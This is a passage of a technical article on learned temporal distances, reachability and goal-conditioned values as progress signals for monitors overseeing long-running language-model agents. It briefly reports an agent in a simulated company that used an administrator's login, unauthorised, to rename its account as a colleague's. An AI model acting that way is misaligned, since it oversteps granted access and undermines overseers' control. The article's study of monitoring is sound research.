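# Learned temporal distance and reachability as signals of an agent's progress

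## What is a temporal distance, and what could it tell someone watching an agent?

A temporal distance is an estimate of the number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards. Researchers in that field use temporal distances mainly to train agents and plan routes. A related estimate, reachability, is the probability that the agent can get to the goal at all, or within a stated number of steps. A model can learn both from recordings of past behaviour, so nobody has to write a measure of progress for each task.

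Temporal distances might also help someone oversee an agent. Agents built on language models now work for hours, over hundreds of steps, on software, data and research tasks. An overseer, meaning a person or system that watches an agent work and can stop, correct or question it, has to decide whether to let a given run continue. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, treats running one for a long time without a human watching every step as a problem in its own right. An estimate of the number of steps remaining could help the overseer judge how far along the agent is, depending on what exactly the number estimates.

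### The overseer's problem

Most long tasks give a definite result only at the end, when the tests pass or fail. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that result leaves out. In 30 of the benchmark's 77 tasks, an agent working in a computer terminal had to reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program from examples of its output. On these tasks, 15 models averaged 0.221 under pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 under grading that gave credit for partial achievements. The size of the gap depends on how generous the partial credit is, but a pass-or-fail score of zero can mean either hours of useful work or no work at all.

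Mistakes that cause a run to fail tend to come early, so waiting for the final result wastes much of the run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and a visible symptom was 67% of the run. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95.

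The obvious remedy is to grade the run as it goes. Li and colleagues do this with a checker that scores the state of each task every 30 minutes, but somebody has to build the checker. For each of the benchmark's 46 original tasks, that meant creating a plausible project, a reproducible solution, hidden tests and a grader for partial credit. This is practical for benchmark builders, who reuse the tasks for every new model, but not for someone who gives an agent a new job every day. The 30 reconstruction tasks take less work because they share one six-stage ladder, but each still needs a working reference program to compare against, and an overseer who already had that program wouldn't need the agent.

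A monitor is a procedure that reads an agent's run as it happens and gives a score or an alarm. A progress signal is any number meant to measure how far a run has advanced towards its goal. Learned temporal distance is one of several signals a monitor could use. Another is the agent's uncertainty, which is a different kind of signal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that, across five models and three research benchmarks, uncertainty measures predicted failure only weakly until a run was 80–90% complete.

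### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

An overseer can easily count the steps an agent has taken, but the count is less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The run came to 98 actions, and for the last 81 turns the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply to a message it had sent to the wrong person. Even in healthier runs the count is a poor guide to progress, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Agents also differ in how many steps they need. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task and MiniMax M3 needed 218. The comparison is rough because the two models did not solve the same tasks, but step 60 is evidently late in one agent's run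 and early in another's.

A temporal distance estimates the number of steps remaining to the goal. In the waiting run, a correct estimate would have stayed flat while the step count climbed. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) defines progress over a stretch of k steps as the drop in temporal distance to the goal from the start of the stretch to its end. If the environment is deterministic and the distance is the shortest possible, the drop can be at most k. A drop of k means the agent wasted no steps, a drop of zero means it ended no closer to the goal, and a negative drop means it ended farther away.

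The probability of success can change independently of the number of steps remaining. An agent may be one command away from finishing, but that command may often wreck the database. *ChronoSRL* (2026), a method for training agents to reach goals, learns its distance only from goals that the agent reached. Two actions that lead to the goal in the same number of steps therefore get the same target distance, even if one succeeds far more often. To account for this, the method uses a separate predictor of success, which also trains on attempts that had not reached the goal when the recording stopped.

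An agent can also make quick and reliable progress by means that nobody would approve. Before sending its message, the agent in the simulated company had used an administrator's login to change the name on its account to the colleague's. Nothing in the task authorised that. Wang and colleagues distinguish task completion, which requires only that the desired outcome holds at the end, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that the agent was authorised to take every action and that the task's standing conditions held throughout. If the message had reached the right person and a reply had come, the agent would have been closer to its goal and its temporal distance would correctly have fallen, even with the renamed account still in place. A count of steps to the goal doesn't reflect such a breach unless someone writes the prohibition into the goal.

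### Hitting times and values

A state is everything about the agent and its surroundings that matters for what can happen next. For an agent in a terminal, that means the files, the running processes and whatever the agent has in memory. An action takes the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The goal g is, in most of this literature, itself a state. (For an agent that works from written instructions it is more like a large set of acceptable end states, which makes the idea harder to carry over.)

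The basic quantity is the hitting time. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, who call it the arrival time, define it as

$$T^{\pi}(s,g) = \min\{t \ge 0 : s_t = g\},$$

the number of steps until a run that starts in s and follows π first reaches g, with $T = \infty$ if it never does. Where chance plays a part, the hitting time varies from run to run. A temporal distance squeezes that spread into one number. The average is the natural choice, but the plain average becomes infinite as soon as there is any chance of never arriving.

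The goal-conditioned value gets around this by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later arrivals count for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T^{\pi}(s,g)}\big], \qquad \gamma^{\infty} = 0.$$

With γ = 0.99, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in 10 steps has a value of about 0.90, one at 100 steps about 0.37, and one at 500 steps less than 0.01. Chowdhury and colleagues interpret the value as the probability of reaching the goal before the run stops, if each step has a 1 − γ chance of stopping it.

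In a world without chance, the best achievable value is $V^* = \gamma^{d^*}$, where $d^*$ is the fewest steps to the goal, so one can compute either value or distance from the other. In a world with chance, the value combines the number of steps remaining with the probability of success, and an overseer who sees only the value cannot separate the two. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a value of 0.37 could mean certain arrival in 100 steps, or a 37% chance of arriving at once and otherwise never.

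### Why there and back can differ

Everyday distances are symmetric, and temporal distances usually aren't. Deleting a directory takes one command, and rebuilding its contents may take a week. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, use the example of a mountain, which is harder to climb than to slide down. The right mathematical object is a quasimetric: a distance that is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and obeys the triangle inequality

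$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z),$$

but need not be the same in both directions.

The triangle inequality holds for shortest routes because one way to get from x to z is through y, so the shortest route can't be longer than that. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a slightly different kind of goal-conditioned value, where each step has a penalty and the value is minus the expected total penalty. These expected totals always form a quasimetric under the best policy, but may not under an ordinary one. For example, an agent might go quickly from x to y and from y to z, yet wander when told to go from x to z. Myers and colleagues restore the inequality in environments with randomness by redefining the distance as a log-ratio of discounted visits, which they call the successor distance.

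Some learned distances ignore direction. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Doan and colleagues (2019) define the distance between two states as the average absolute difference between the times at which a run visits them, which is the same whichever state came first. They say they use the word "distance" loosely. Ignoring direction does little harm when they check whether a simulated robot has arrived near its goal. It would matter more to an overseer, who needs to know whether the agent can get back from where it has gone.

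### Whose steps?

A temporal distance also depends on the policy the agent follows, a point Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make explicitly in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*. The behavioural distance is the number of steps to the goal under the policy that produced the recorded data, and the optimal distance is the number under the best possible policy. Methods that learn by comparing pairs of moments from the same recording typically estimate the behavioural distance, while methods descended from Q-learning, which builds up estimates of the best action one step at a time, aim to estimate the optimal one.

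An overseer needs the behavioural distance to estimate when an agent will finish, and the optimal distance to know how much work remains in principle. The behavioural distance should be learned from recordings of the same agent or a similar one, because a distance learned from experts will be too low for a novice. Suppose an agent keeps running the same failing test with five steps of real work left. The optimal distance stays at five, but the behavioural distance may be fifty if the recordings contain enough of these loops. With both numbers, an overseer could tell a long task from a struggling agent, whereas a single unlabelled number could mean either.

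Both distances are measured in steps, not minutes. Li and colleagues found that the average time per step ranged from 23 seconds for MiniMax M3 to 141 seconds for Hunyuan hy4, so sixty remaining steps would take MiniMax M3 about 23 minutes and Hunyuan hy4 about 2 hours 20 minutes.

### A five-state example

Consider an agent that has to migrate a company's data to a new system. There are five states. From Start, the careful course leads to Backed-up, then to Migrated, then to Done, at one step each. From Start the agent may instead migrate without a backup. With probability 0.9 this leads to Migrated in one step, and with probability 0.1 it leads to Lost, which has no exit. Done is absorbing, meaning that a run which gets there stays there. The hitting times of Done are:

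| From | Steps until Done |
|---|---|
| Start, backing up first | 3 |
| Start, migrating without a backup | 2 with probability 0.9, infinite with probability 0.1 |
| Backed-up | 2 |
| Migrated | 1 |
| Done | 0 |
| Lost | infinite |

The hitting time from Done back to Start is infinite, so the example is as asymmetric as it could be. In the row for Migrated, the hitting time is 1 whichever way the agent got there. An overseer who sees only the distance at that point cannot tell whether the agent made a backup or took a one-in-ten risk with the company's data and got lucky.

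### What "task-agnostic" would require

Anyone could write a progress measure by hand for five states, but it would be useless for the next task, and hand-written measures can mislead even on the task they were written for. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues criticize straight-line distance, a common default for robots, on these grounds, because a state can be close to the goal on the map but many actions away from it, as when a maze wall separates them.

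A progress signal is task-agnostic if one method, or one trained model, works for a new goal without new labels. Requiring only one method is the weaker condition, because it allows retraining for every new domain as long as the recipe stays the same and nobody has to label individual steps. Requiring one trained model means that an existing network must immediately give a usable estimate for a goal it has never seen, which is what a person with a new job each morning needs. *DeltaTTG* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. It presents a meter for language-model agents that estimates how many tokens (the word fragments such models produce) an agent still has to generate before it succeeds. The training targets require only recorded runs, each marked as a success or failure. A separate meter is trained for each of three domains, and each meter works for agents of different families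 and sizes without retraining.

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG-learning, in which a program learns the distance to a goal that may change while it works. Kaelbling's companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, defines that distance as the expected number of steps to the goal after a given first action, with the best policy from then on. It also describes how the program can learn about new goals with little extra experience. After each step, the program updates its estimates for every possible goal, not just the current one, because where a step leads does not depend on where the agent was trying to go. With changing goals, this method needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. However, it required a table with an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which is feasible only in small worlds.

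In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed the successor representation, which describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit each other state from there, with later visits discounted. Kaelbling's measure instead counts steps.

Neural networks later replaced the tables. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trained one to predict the number of steps between two moments from the same recorded run. Using camera images alone, a robotic hand learned in eight hours to turn a valve by 180 degrees. A person supplied ten preference labels to identify the goal, but the network learned the distance without human labels. However, every training pair comes from a run that got from one moment to the other, so the network learns the average number of steps only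 among runs that arrive. Hartikainen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small example much like the data migration, in which a risky route has a distance of 2 however unlikely it is to succeed.

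## How does contrastive learning turn recorded behaviour into a distance?

Hartikainen and colleagues trained their network only on pairs of moments from the same run. Contrastive learning adds random pairs. The model gets a state and several candidate states, one of which came later in the same recording while the rest are random, and learns to pick the one that came later. This is easier when runs from the state reach that candidate sooner and more often, and the model's scores can be converted algebraically into a temporal distance.

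### From visit counts to a distribution over futures

For any starting state, the discounted visit counts in Dayan's successor representation add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution over future states:

$$p_\gamma^{\pi}(g\mid s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,P^{\pi}(s_k=g\mid s_0=s).$$

A sample from this distribution is the state the agent is in after a random number of steps k, chosen with probability (1 − γ)γ^k. The average number of steps is 9 with γ = 0.9 and 99 with γ = 0.99. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) calls the distribution the successor measure. The probability it assigns to g is 1 − γ times the expected discounted return of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends at g. The goal-conditioned value from the first section counts only the first arrival, so it differs from this probability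 whenever the agent can leave the goal again.

Nobody can write out a full table of visit counts for camera images or file systems. Successor features shrink the problem by summing learned features of the visited states instead of counting visits to each state. Contrastive methods replace the table with two networks. One turns the present state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns the goal into a vector ψ(g). A score f(s, a, g), called the critic, measures how well the two vectors match, often by their inner product. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as "effectively a kernelized successor representation", meaning that comparisons between short vectors stand in for the table's entries.

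### Picking the real future out of a line-up

To make a training example, the program picks a random moment in a recording and notes the state s and action a. It then draws a look-ahead k as above and takes the state k steps later as the positive. The negatives are states drawn from the whole pool of recordings, without regard to s and a. In practice they are usually the positives of the other examples in the same batch. If g₁ is the positive and g₂ to g_K are the negatives, the standard loss, InfoNCE, is

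$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g_1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the real future among the candidates, so the loss is small when this probability is high.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible critic. If candidate j is the real one, then g_j came from p(g | s, a) and all the others came from the general pool p(g). The likelihood of the whole line-up is then proportional to p(g_j | s, a)/p(g_j), and the correct probability for candidate j is that ratio divided by the sum of the same ratios over all candidates. The fraction in the loss matches it exactly when

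$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)} + c.$$

Dividing by p(g) corrects for states that are common across recordings. If most recordings end on the same screen, seeing that screen after a particular state is weak evidence that the two are connected.

The term c must be the same for every candidate goal, but it may still vary with s and a. This variation doesn't affect the choice between goals, but it would invalidate a comparison between two starting states. Myers and colleagues also train on the reverse task, where the goal is fixed and the model picks the state that led to it. With both losses, c must be a single constant.

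### Why the score is not yet a distance

A high score means that the goal tends to follow soon, so flipping the score's sign gives a number that tends to be lower for nearer goals. That number also depends on how common the goal is in the data, and it is not zero from a state to itself, as a distance should be. In the five-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose that all recordings follow the careful course and that training examples start equally often from each of its four states. Done then makes up 86% of the sampled futures and Backed-up less than 5%. Ignoring the constant, the flipped score is −0.15 from Done to itself and −0.74 from Backed-up to itself. From Start to Backed-up, which is one step away, it is −0.64, lower than from Done to itself.

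Myers and colleagues repair this by subtracting the state's score for the goal from the goal's score for itself. Both scores contain the same p(g) and the same constant, so these cancel and leave the log-ratio of two discounted visit probabilities. Their successor distance is the smallest value of this log-ratio over all policies:

$$d_{SD}(s,g) = \min_{\pi}\,\log\frac{p_\gamma^{\pi}(g\mid g)}{p_\gamma^{\pi}(g\mid s)}.$$

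A lemma in the same paper makes the formula easier to interpret. A run from s pays no visits to g before it first arrives, after T steps. From then on it behaves like any run that starts in g, only T steps late. Therefore

$$p_\gamma^{\pi}(g\mid s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T^{\pi}(s,g)}\big]\;p_\gamma^{\pi}(g\mid g),$$

and dividing by the visits that start from g removes everything that happens after the first arrival. What remains is minus the logarithm of the goal-conditioned value from the first section, under the best policy.

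When a monitor follows one run towards a fixed goal, the critic's score rises by exactly as much as the successor distance falls, so the raw score shows whether the agent is getting closer without the subtraction. Measuring the remaining distance, or comparing progress on two different goals, requires the subtraction.

The definition also uses the best policy, while the recordings come from whatever policy the agent was following. Myers and colleagues prove that the same formula is a quasimetric for a process with one fixed policy, and that version is closer to what contrastive training estimates. The result is a behavioural distance, which often mixes the behaviour of several policies. For instance, the recordings that Mohamed and colleagues use come from the successive policies the agent followed while learning.

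### The careful course of the data migration

On the careful course, a run always reaches Done three steps after Start and then stays there. So p(Done | Done) = 1 and p(Done | Start) = 0.9³ = 0.729, which gives a successor distance of −ln 0.729 = 0.316.

| From | Discounted probability of Done | Successor distance | Divided by ln(1/0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.729 | 0.316 | 3 |
| Backed-up | 0.81 | 0.211 | 2 |
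| Migrated | 0.9 | 0.105 | 1 |
| Done | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each certain step adds ln(1/γ) to the successor distance, so the raw number is not a count of steps. This increment is 0.105 when γ = 0.9 and 0.010 when γ = 0.99, so the same three steps would give 0.030 with the larger discount factor. An overseer cannot interpret a successor distance without knowing its γ, and two monitors with different discount factors will give distances for the same run that differ by a constant multiple.

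Dividing by ln(1/γ) recovers the steps exactly only when the arrival time is certain. Suppose a run arrives after either 2 or 10 steps, with equal odds. The average is 6 steps. The average of 0.9² and 0.9¹⁰ is 0.579, which converts to 5.2 steps, because discounting gives early arrivals more weight. (If some runs never arrive, as on the risky route without a backup, the number also absorbs the chance of failure.)

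### The triangle inequality through a waypoint

The proof that the successor distance obeys the triangle inequality rests on a simple plan: go to a waypoint w first, then switch to the best policy for reaching g. Write V* for the highest achievable goal-conditioned value. Runs that reach g by way of w contribute V*(s, w) × V*(w, g), because discounts multiply when delays add. Some runs may stumble on g before they get to w, and those can only do better. The plan is therefore worth at least the product, and the best policy is worth at least as much as the plan:

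$$V^*(s,g) \;\ge\; V^*(s,w)\,V^*(w,g).$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality, which gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The plan needs memory, since the agent has to know whether it has already passed w, and V* covers only policies that depend on just the current state. The inequality still holds because, for a single fixed goal, some memoryless policy always does at least as well as the plan.

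In the data migration, the two sides are equal (0.316 = 0.105 + 0.211) because every careful run passes through Backed-up. Myers and colleagues give an example where the two sides differ. A process moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3 with equal odds, and from either of those to state 4. With γ = 0.9, the distance from state 1 to state 4 is 0.211, equivalent to two steps. The distance from state 1 to state 2 is 0.799, equivalent to 7.6 steps, although every run that reaches state 2 does so in one step. A milestone that half of all successful runs skip can therefore have a much larger distance than the goal that follows it.

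The theory assumes a discrete set of states, and the distance from one state to another is infinite when the second can't be reached from the first. Such unreachable states are common in the tasks an overseer cares about, including the data migration.

### Two ways to train it

The triangle inequality would hold automatically if the probabilities were exact. Estimates from a finite set of recordings violate it, so Myers and colleagues represent the distance with a quasimetric network, whose output satisfies the inequality for any weights. Their method, contrastive metric distillation, has two versions.

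The one-step version builds the subtraction into the critic from the start:

$$f(s,a,g) = c(g) - d(s,a,g).$$

Here d is the quasimetric network, and c is an ordinary network that takes only the goal as input. Training uses the same contrastive loss as before. The term c accounts for how common the goal is and how long runs stay there, and the program discards it after training. With enough data and flexible enough networks, d equals the successor distance.

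The two-step version trains an ordinary critic, computes the difference between the goal's score and the state's score, and then fits the quasimetric network to that difference. When the goal followed the state in a recording, the distance may exceed the critic's estimate only by a small tolerance. For all pairings in the batch, including those that never occurred in a run, the fit penalises any distance below the estimate. The aim is to be conservative about which goals the agent can reach. This version suits someone who already has a trained contrastive model and wants a distance from it.

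The quasimetric network also estimates distances for journeys that nobody recorded. If some recordings go from A to B and others from B to C, a plain classifier learns that A and C never occur together and scores them as far apart. In the quasimetric network, the triangle inequality keeps the distance from A to C to at most the sum of the two legs. This is useful for planning, but an overseer has to interpret the distance differently, because no recorded agent made the whole journey and a new agent might not manage to join the two legs either.

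### What the control experiments measured

Myers and colleagues first tested this joining of legs in a two-dimensional navigation task. They recorded four kinds of one-way journey, so many pairs of places never appeared in the same recording. An agent that followed the learned distance reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. Paths drawn by always moving to the nearby point with the smallest distance to the goal also followed the direction of the recorded journeys.

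The second experiment used AntMaze, a benchmark in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze after learning only from recordings. Two of the informative comparisons were with Quasimetric RL, which has the same kind of network but learns a distance based on hitting times, and Contrastive RL, which uses the same contrastive training without the quasimetric network.

| AntMaze dataset | One-step | Two-step | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL |
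|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 90.3 | 97.0 | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| medium-play | 78.0 | 72.3 | 76.5 | 72.6 |
| large-play | 68.0 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 48.6 |
| large-diverse | 74.5 | 63.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 |

The figures are success rates in percent. On large-diverse, the one-step version leads by about 20 points. On medium-play, it matches quasimetric RL to within the error bars. All the networks were small, and each method's score is its best during training. The table is therefore some evidence that both the definition and the triangle inequality help, but it doesn't show how much either would matter at a larger scale.

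None of these scores measures whether the distance is accurate. An agent that picks the action with the smallest distance to the goal makes the same choice under any change that preserves the order of the distances, such as doubling or squaring them. Control also depends on much besides the distance. When Korniak and colleagues let contrastive RL work with three consecutive actions at a time instead of one, success on a puzzle task with noisy recordings rose from 1% to 42%, and average success on the manipulation tasks rose by about a third in relative terms. They found that a sequence of actions gives the critic more information about the goal than a single action does, but the agent was also acting in blocks of three. A control score cannot separate the two effects. The paper on the successor distance does not compare the learned distances with true step counts.

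### Recognising the episode instead of the progress

The contrastive task has a shortcut that is particularly bad for monitoring. If the recordings cover the data migration at a hundred companies, and the company's name is visible in every state, a model can nearly always pick the real future from the candidates by matching names. Such a model would have excellent accuracy in training but be useless as a progress signal, because it would place Backed-up and Migrated equally close to Done. The formula for the best critic does contain the timing, but once a model matches names, learning the timing improves the loss very little because few of the random negatives come from the same company.

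Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*, found this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a maze. Each recording had its own pattern of walls. Standard contrastive training reached nearly 100% accuracy almost at once, but its distances correlated poorly with the true ones. Plots of the learned vectors showed that each recording formed a separate, tight cluster. The same happened in Digit Jumper, another puzzle whose board stays fixed throughout a run.

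Their remedy is to draw some of the negatives from the same recording as the positive, where the walls are no help. In the idealised version, all negatives share the context C, meaning everything that stays constant during the run. If X is a state and X₊ a later one, the objective is then a lower bound on

$$I(X;X_+) - I(X_+;C),$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model gets credit for what the present state reveals about the future, minus what the context alone would have revealed. The practical version needs no list of what counts as context. It simply puts two or more pairs from each recording into the same batch, so that they serve as negatives for each other. Two pairs per recording helped in every puzzle they tested, and using only negatives from the same recording made performance worse.

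Ziarko and colleagues also come closer than most to testing the distance itself. For each recording, they ranked the states by learned distance to the final state and compared the ranking with the true order. On recordings of a simulated robot hand, the rank correlation was above 0.9 with the new negatives and between 0.5 and 0.8 without them. The new negatives clearly improve the representation, but this is a weak test for an overseer, because a plain count of elapsed steps would score a perfect 1 within any single successful recording. The training data contained only successful runs, so this measure doesn't show whether the distance would level off when an agent stalls.

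Their results without search are a more demanding test of the distances. The program always moves to the neighbouring state with the smallest learned distance to the goal, so a perfect distance would produce the shortest solution. On Rubik's Cube, where 26 moves are always enough, the new method solved every test position within 6,000 moves but needed 449 on average, compared with 1,830 for standard contrastive training. On a sliding-tile puzzle, the averages were 82 moves for the new method, 120 for standard contrastive training, and 1,054 for a network trained to predict the number of steps between two states. The contrastive distances therefore guide the program towards the goal more reliably than the predicted step counts do. They are still far from exact, which is partly to be expected because the training runs for both puzzles consisted of random moves. Ziarko and colleagues report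 that their distances follow the order of the true distances but are not proportional to them, so half the distance need not mean half the steps.

The model learns to represent whatever helps with the classification, and this has a benefit too. Mohamed and colleagues put their agent in an environment with a screen of random noise, a standard trap for methods that seek out novelty, and its performance did not change. Noise that is fresh at every step doesn't help the model identify which future is real, so training doesn't push the model to represent it. The model does still represent details such as a company's name or a wall pattern, because they help a great deal.

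### When the goal is a written instruction

The shortcut becomes harder to avoid when the goal is a sentence. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot model to produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. Its contrastive loss matches the present state and action with the right instruction. But the instruction stays the same throughout a recording, so the first and last frames have the same target. Zhang and colleagues write that this direction of the loss mainly separates one task from another and is "largely agnostic to temporal distance to task completion". Giving later frames more weight does not help, because it changes how strongly the model learns from each frame but leaves the target the same.

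They account for time in the reverse direction, where the instruction is fixed and the model spreads its probability over the frames in the batch. Frames that belong to the instruction get a target proportional to γ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of steps left in the demonstration. They set γ to 0.995, so a frame 100 steps from the end gets about 0.61 times the weight of the final frame, and one 500 steps from the end gets about 0.08 times. To match these targets, the score has to equal (T − t) ln γ plus a term that depends only on the instruction, so it should rise linearly as the task proceeds.

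That result assumes that the expert never deviates and that every demonstration succeeds. It also holds only for the reverse loss, but the model trains on the sum of both losses, and the other loss pulls every frame of a task towards the same high score. The subtraction that Myers and colleagues use has no equivalent here, because a sentence is not a state and has no score from itself to itself. The score that indicates a finished task therefore differs from one instruction to the next, and a monitor would have to calibrate it on examples of completed work.

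Zhang and colleagues checked the score on one held-out demonstration, in which a robot packs two shoes into a box. With the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 at the start to 0.57 as the lid closed, with local peaks when the robot lifted or placed a shoe. With an instruction about soy sauce and a paper cup, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. The score evidently separated the right task from the wrong one from the first frame, though the wrong instruction was easy to reject because it named objects that were not in the scene. The score was a rougher measure of progress. In theory it should climb steadily, but it fell between the peaks and made its largest jump in the final phase.

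The effect on control was clearer. Adding the contrastive losses to otherwise identical training raised average success from 76.5% to 81.4% on a benchmark of disturbed scenes, and from 20.1% to 31.5% on familiar scenes with new instructions. However, the comparison switches both directions of the loss on or off together, so much of the gain on new instructions could come from better recognising which task the instruction describes, rather than from estimating how much of the task remains.

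## How do goal-conditioned value functions estimate the shortest way to a goal?

Contrastive learning estimates how soon the recorded agents tended to reach a goal. To estimate how soon an agent could reach it, researchers usually change the reward, so that the agent pays a cost of one for every step until it arrives. Without discounting, a policy's value is then minus its average number of steps to the goal. In a world without chance, the best possible value is minus the shortest distance:

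$$V^*(s,g) = -d^*(s,g).$$

Most programs also discount later costs, which bends this relation. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, give the conversion in both directions:

$$V^* = -\frac{1-\gamma^{d^*}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad d^* = \frac{\log\big(1+(1-\gamma)V^*\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.99, the value is 0 at the goal and falls with distance towards −100, the value for a goal that the agent never reaches. It is −9.6 at 10 steps, −63.4 at 100 steps and −99.996 at 1,000 steps. Because the curve flattens, a small error in the value changes the estimated distance much more when the goal is far away. If a network's value is too high by 0.1, a true distance of 10 steps converts to 9.9, but a true distance of 1,000 steps converts to 683. If the value is too low by 0.1 at 1,000 steps, it is below −100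 and corresponds to no distance.

### Passing distances back along a chain

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, builds long distances out of single recorded steps. If a step leads from s to s′, the distance from s should be one more than the distance from s′, so the program repeatedly applies the update

$$d(s,g) \leftarrow 1 + d(s',g), \qquad d(g,g)=0.$$

Suppose no recording covers the whole careful route through the data migration. One run went from Start to Migrated and then timed out, and another went from Migrated to Done. The program starts with every estimate at zero and updates the estimates for all states at once in each round.

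| Round | Start | Backed-up | Migrated | Done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After three rounds, the distance from Start is correct, even though no run went from Start to Done. Researchers call this stitching. Monte Carlo learning uses whole recorded runs and counts the steps between two moments of the same run. Since no run contains both Start and Done, it cannot directly estimate the distance between them.

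When the recordings show several actions from the same state, the program can use the one that gives the smallest distance. Suppose that in half the recordings the agent goes straight from Backed-up to Migrated, and in the other half it spends nine extra steps checking the backup. Runs from Backed-up finish after either 2 or 11 steps. Averaging whole runs gives 6.5 steps, the behavioural distance. TD learning with the minimum gives 2, the optimal distance. TD learning without the minimum also gives 6.5, so stitching alone doesn't make a distance optimal.

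Taking a minimum is risky when the program can't try new actions. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the program may pick an action that appears in no recording, and no data will correct the estimate for that action. Implicit Q-learning, a common remedy, uses only recorded actions. It approximates the best of them with a loss that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other.

### How the errors build up

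In the table, correct distances spread back from Done by one state per round, so a distance of T steps takes about T rounds to learn. Each round fits a network to the previous round's output, including its errors. If each fit is a tenth of a step too low, a distance of 500 steps ends up 50 steps too low. Taking the minimum tends to lower the estimates further, because it favours options whose distances the network underestimates.

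One way to shorten the chain is to join two long estimates at a waypoint instead of adding one step at a time. Each round can then double the distance covered, so 500 steps need nine rounds. Monte Carlo learning avoids the chain altogether because a pair of moments 500 steps apart provides its own target. Myers and colleagues note in their 2025 paper on quasimetric representations that Monte Carlo methods often control agents better than TD methods, despite estimating the behavioural distance. They consider it an open question whether estimating the wrong distance does more harm than the accumulated errors of TD learning.

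### Quasimetric RL pulls the states apart

Quasimetric RL, by Wang and colleagues, finds shortest distances without passing estimates back step by step. They explain it with two objects connected by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart until a chain goes taut, the distance between them equals the length of the shortest chain.

In the method, each recorded step is a link of length one. Training pushes the distances between random pairs of states as high as possible, while holding the distance across each recorded step to at most one:

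$$\max_d\; \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\big[d(s,g)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')}\big[\max(0,\,d(s,s')-1)^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The first average is taken over random states and goals, the second over recorded steps, and ε is a small tolerance. On the careful course, each of the three links has a length of at most 1. The triangle inequality then keeps the distance from Start to Done at or below 3, and the maximisation pushes it up to 3. No recorded step leads away from Done, so nothing limits the distance from Done back to Start.

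Wang and colleagues prove that this recovers the optimal distance exactly if the search covers every possible quasimetric and the training data cover the states and goals well enough. With a flexible network and a small tolerance, it recovers the distance with high probability, up to a known scale and a small error. The optimal distance is a quasimetric, but the intermediate estimates of TD learning may not be, which is why putting a quasimetric network into an ordinary TD method often helps less than expected.

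Quasimetric RL was tested on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. The simulation has few enough states to compute the true distances. All the recordings came from random driving. In plots of the learned distances, quasimetric RL reproduced the pattern of the true optimal distances, while contrastive RL mostly resembled the distances of the random driver.

When the car had to reach nine different states, quasimetric RL scored 85.6 on a scale where a planner with full knowledge scores 100. Contrastive RL scored 53.8 and plain Q-learning 22.1. But Q-learning with a quasimetric network scored 85.5, so most of the improvement over plain Q-learning in this small environment seems to come from the form of the network. On harder robot-arm tasks, a TD method with a quasimetric network was among the worst performers, and quasimetric RL learned much faster.

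### Networks that cannot violate the triangle inequality

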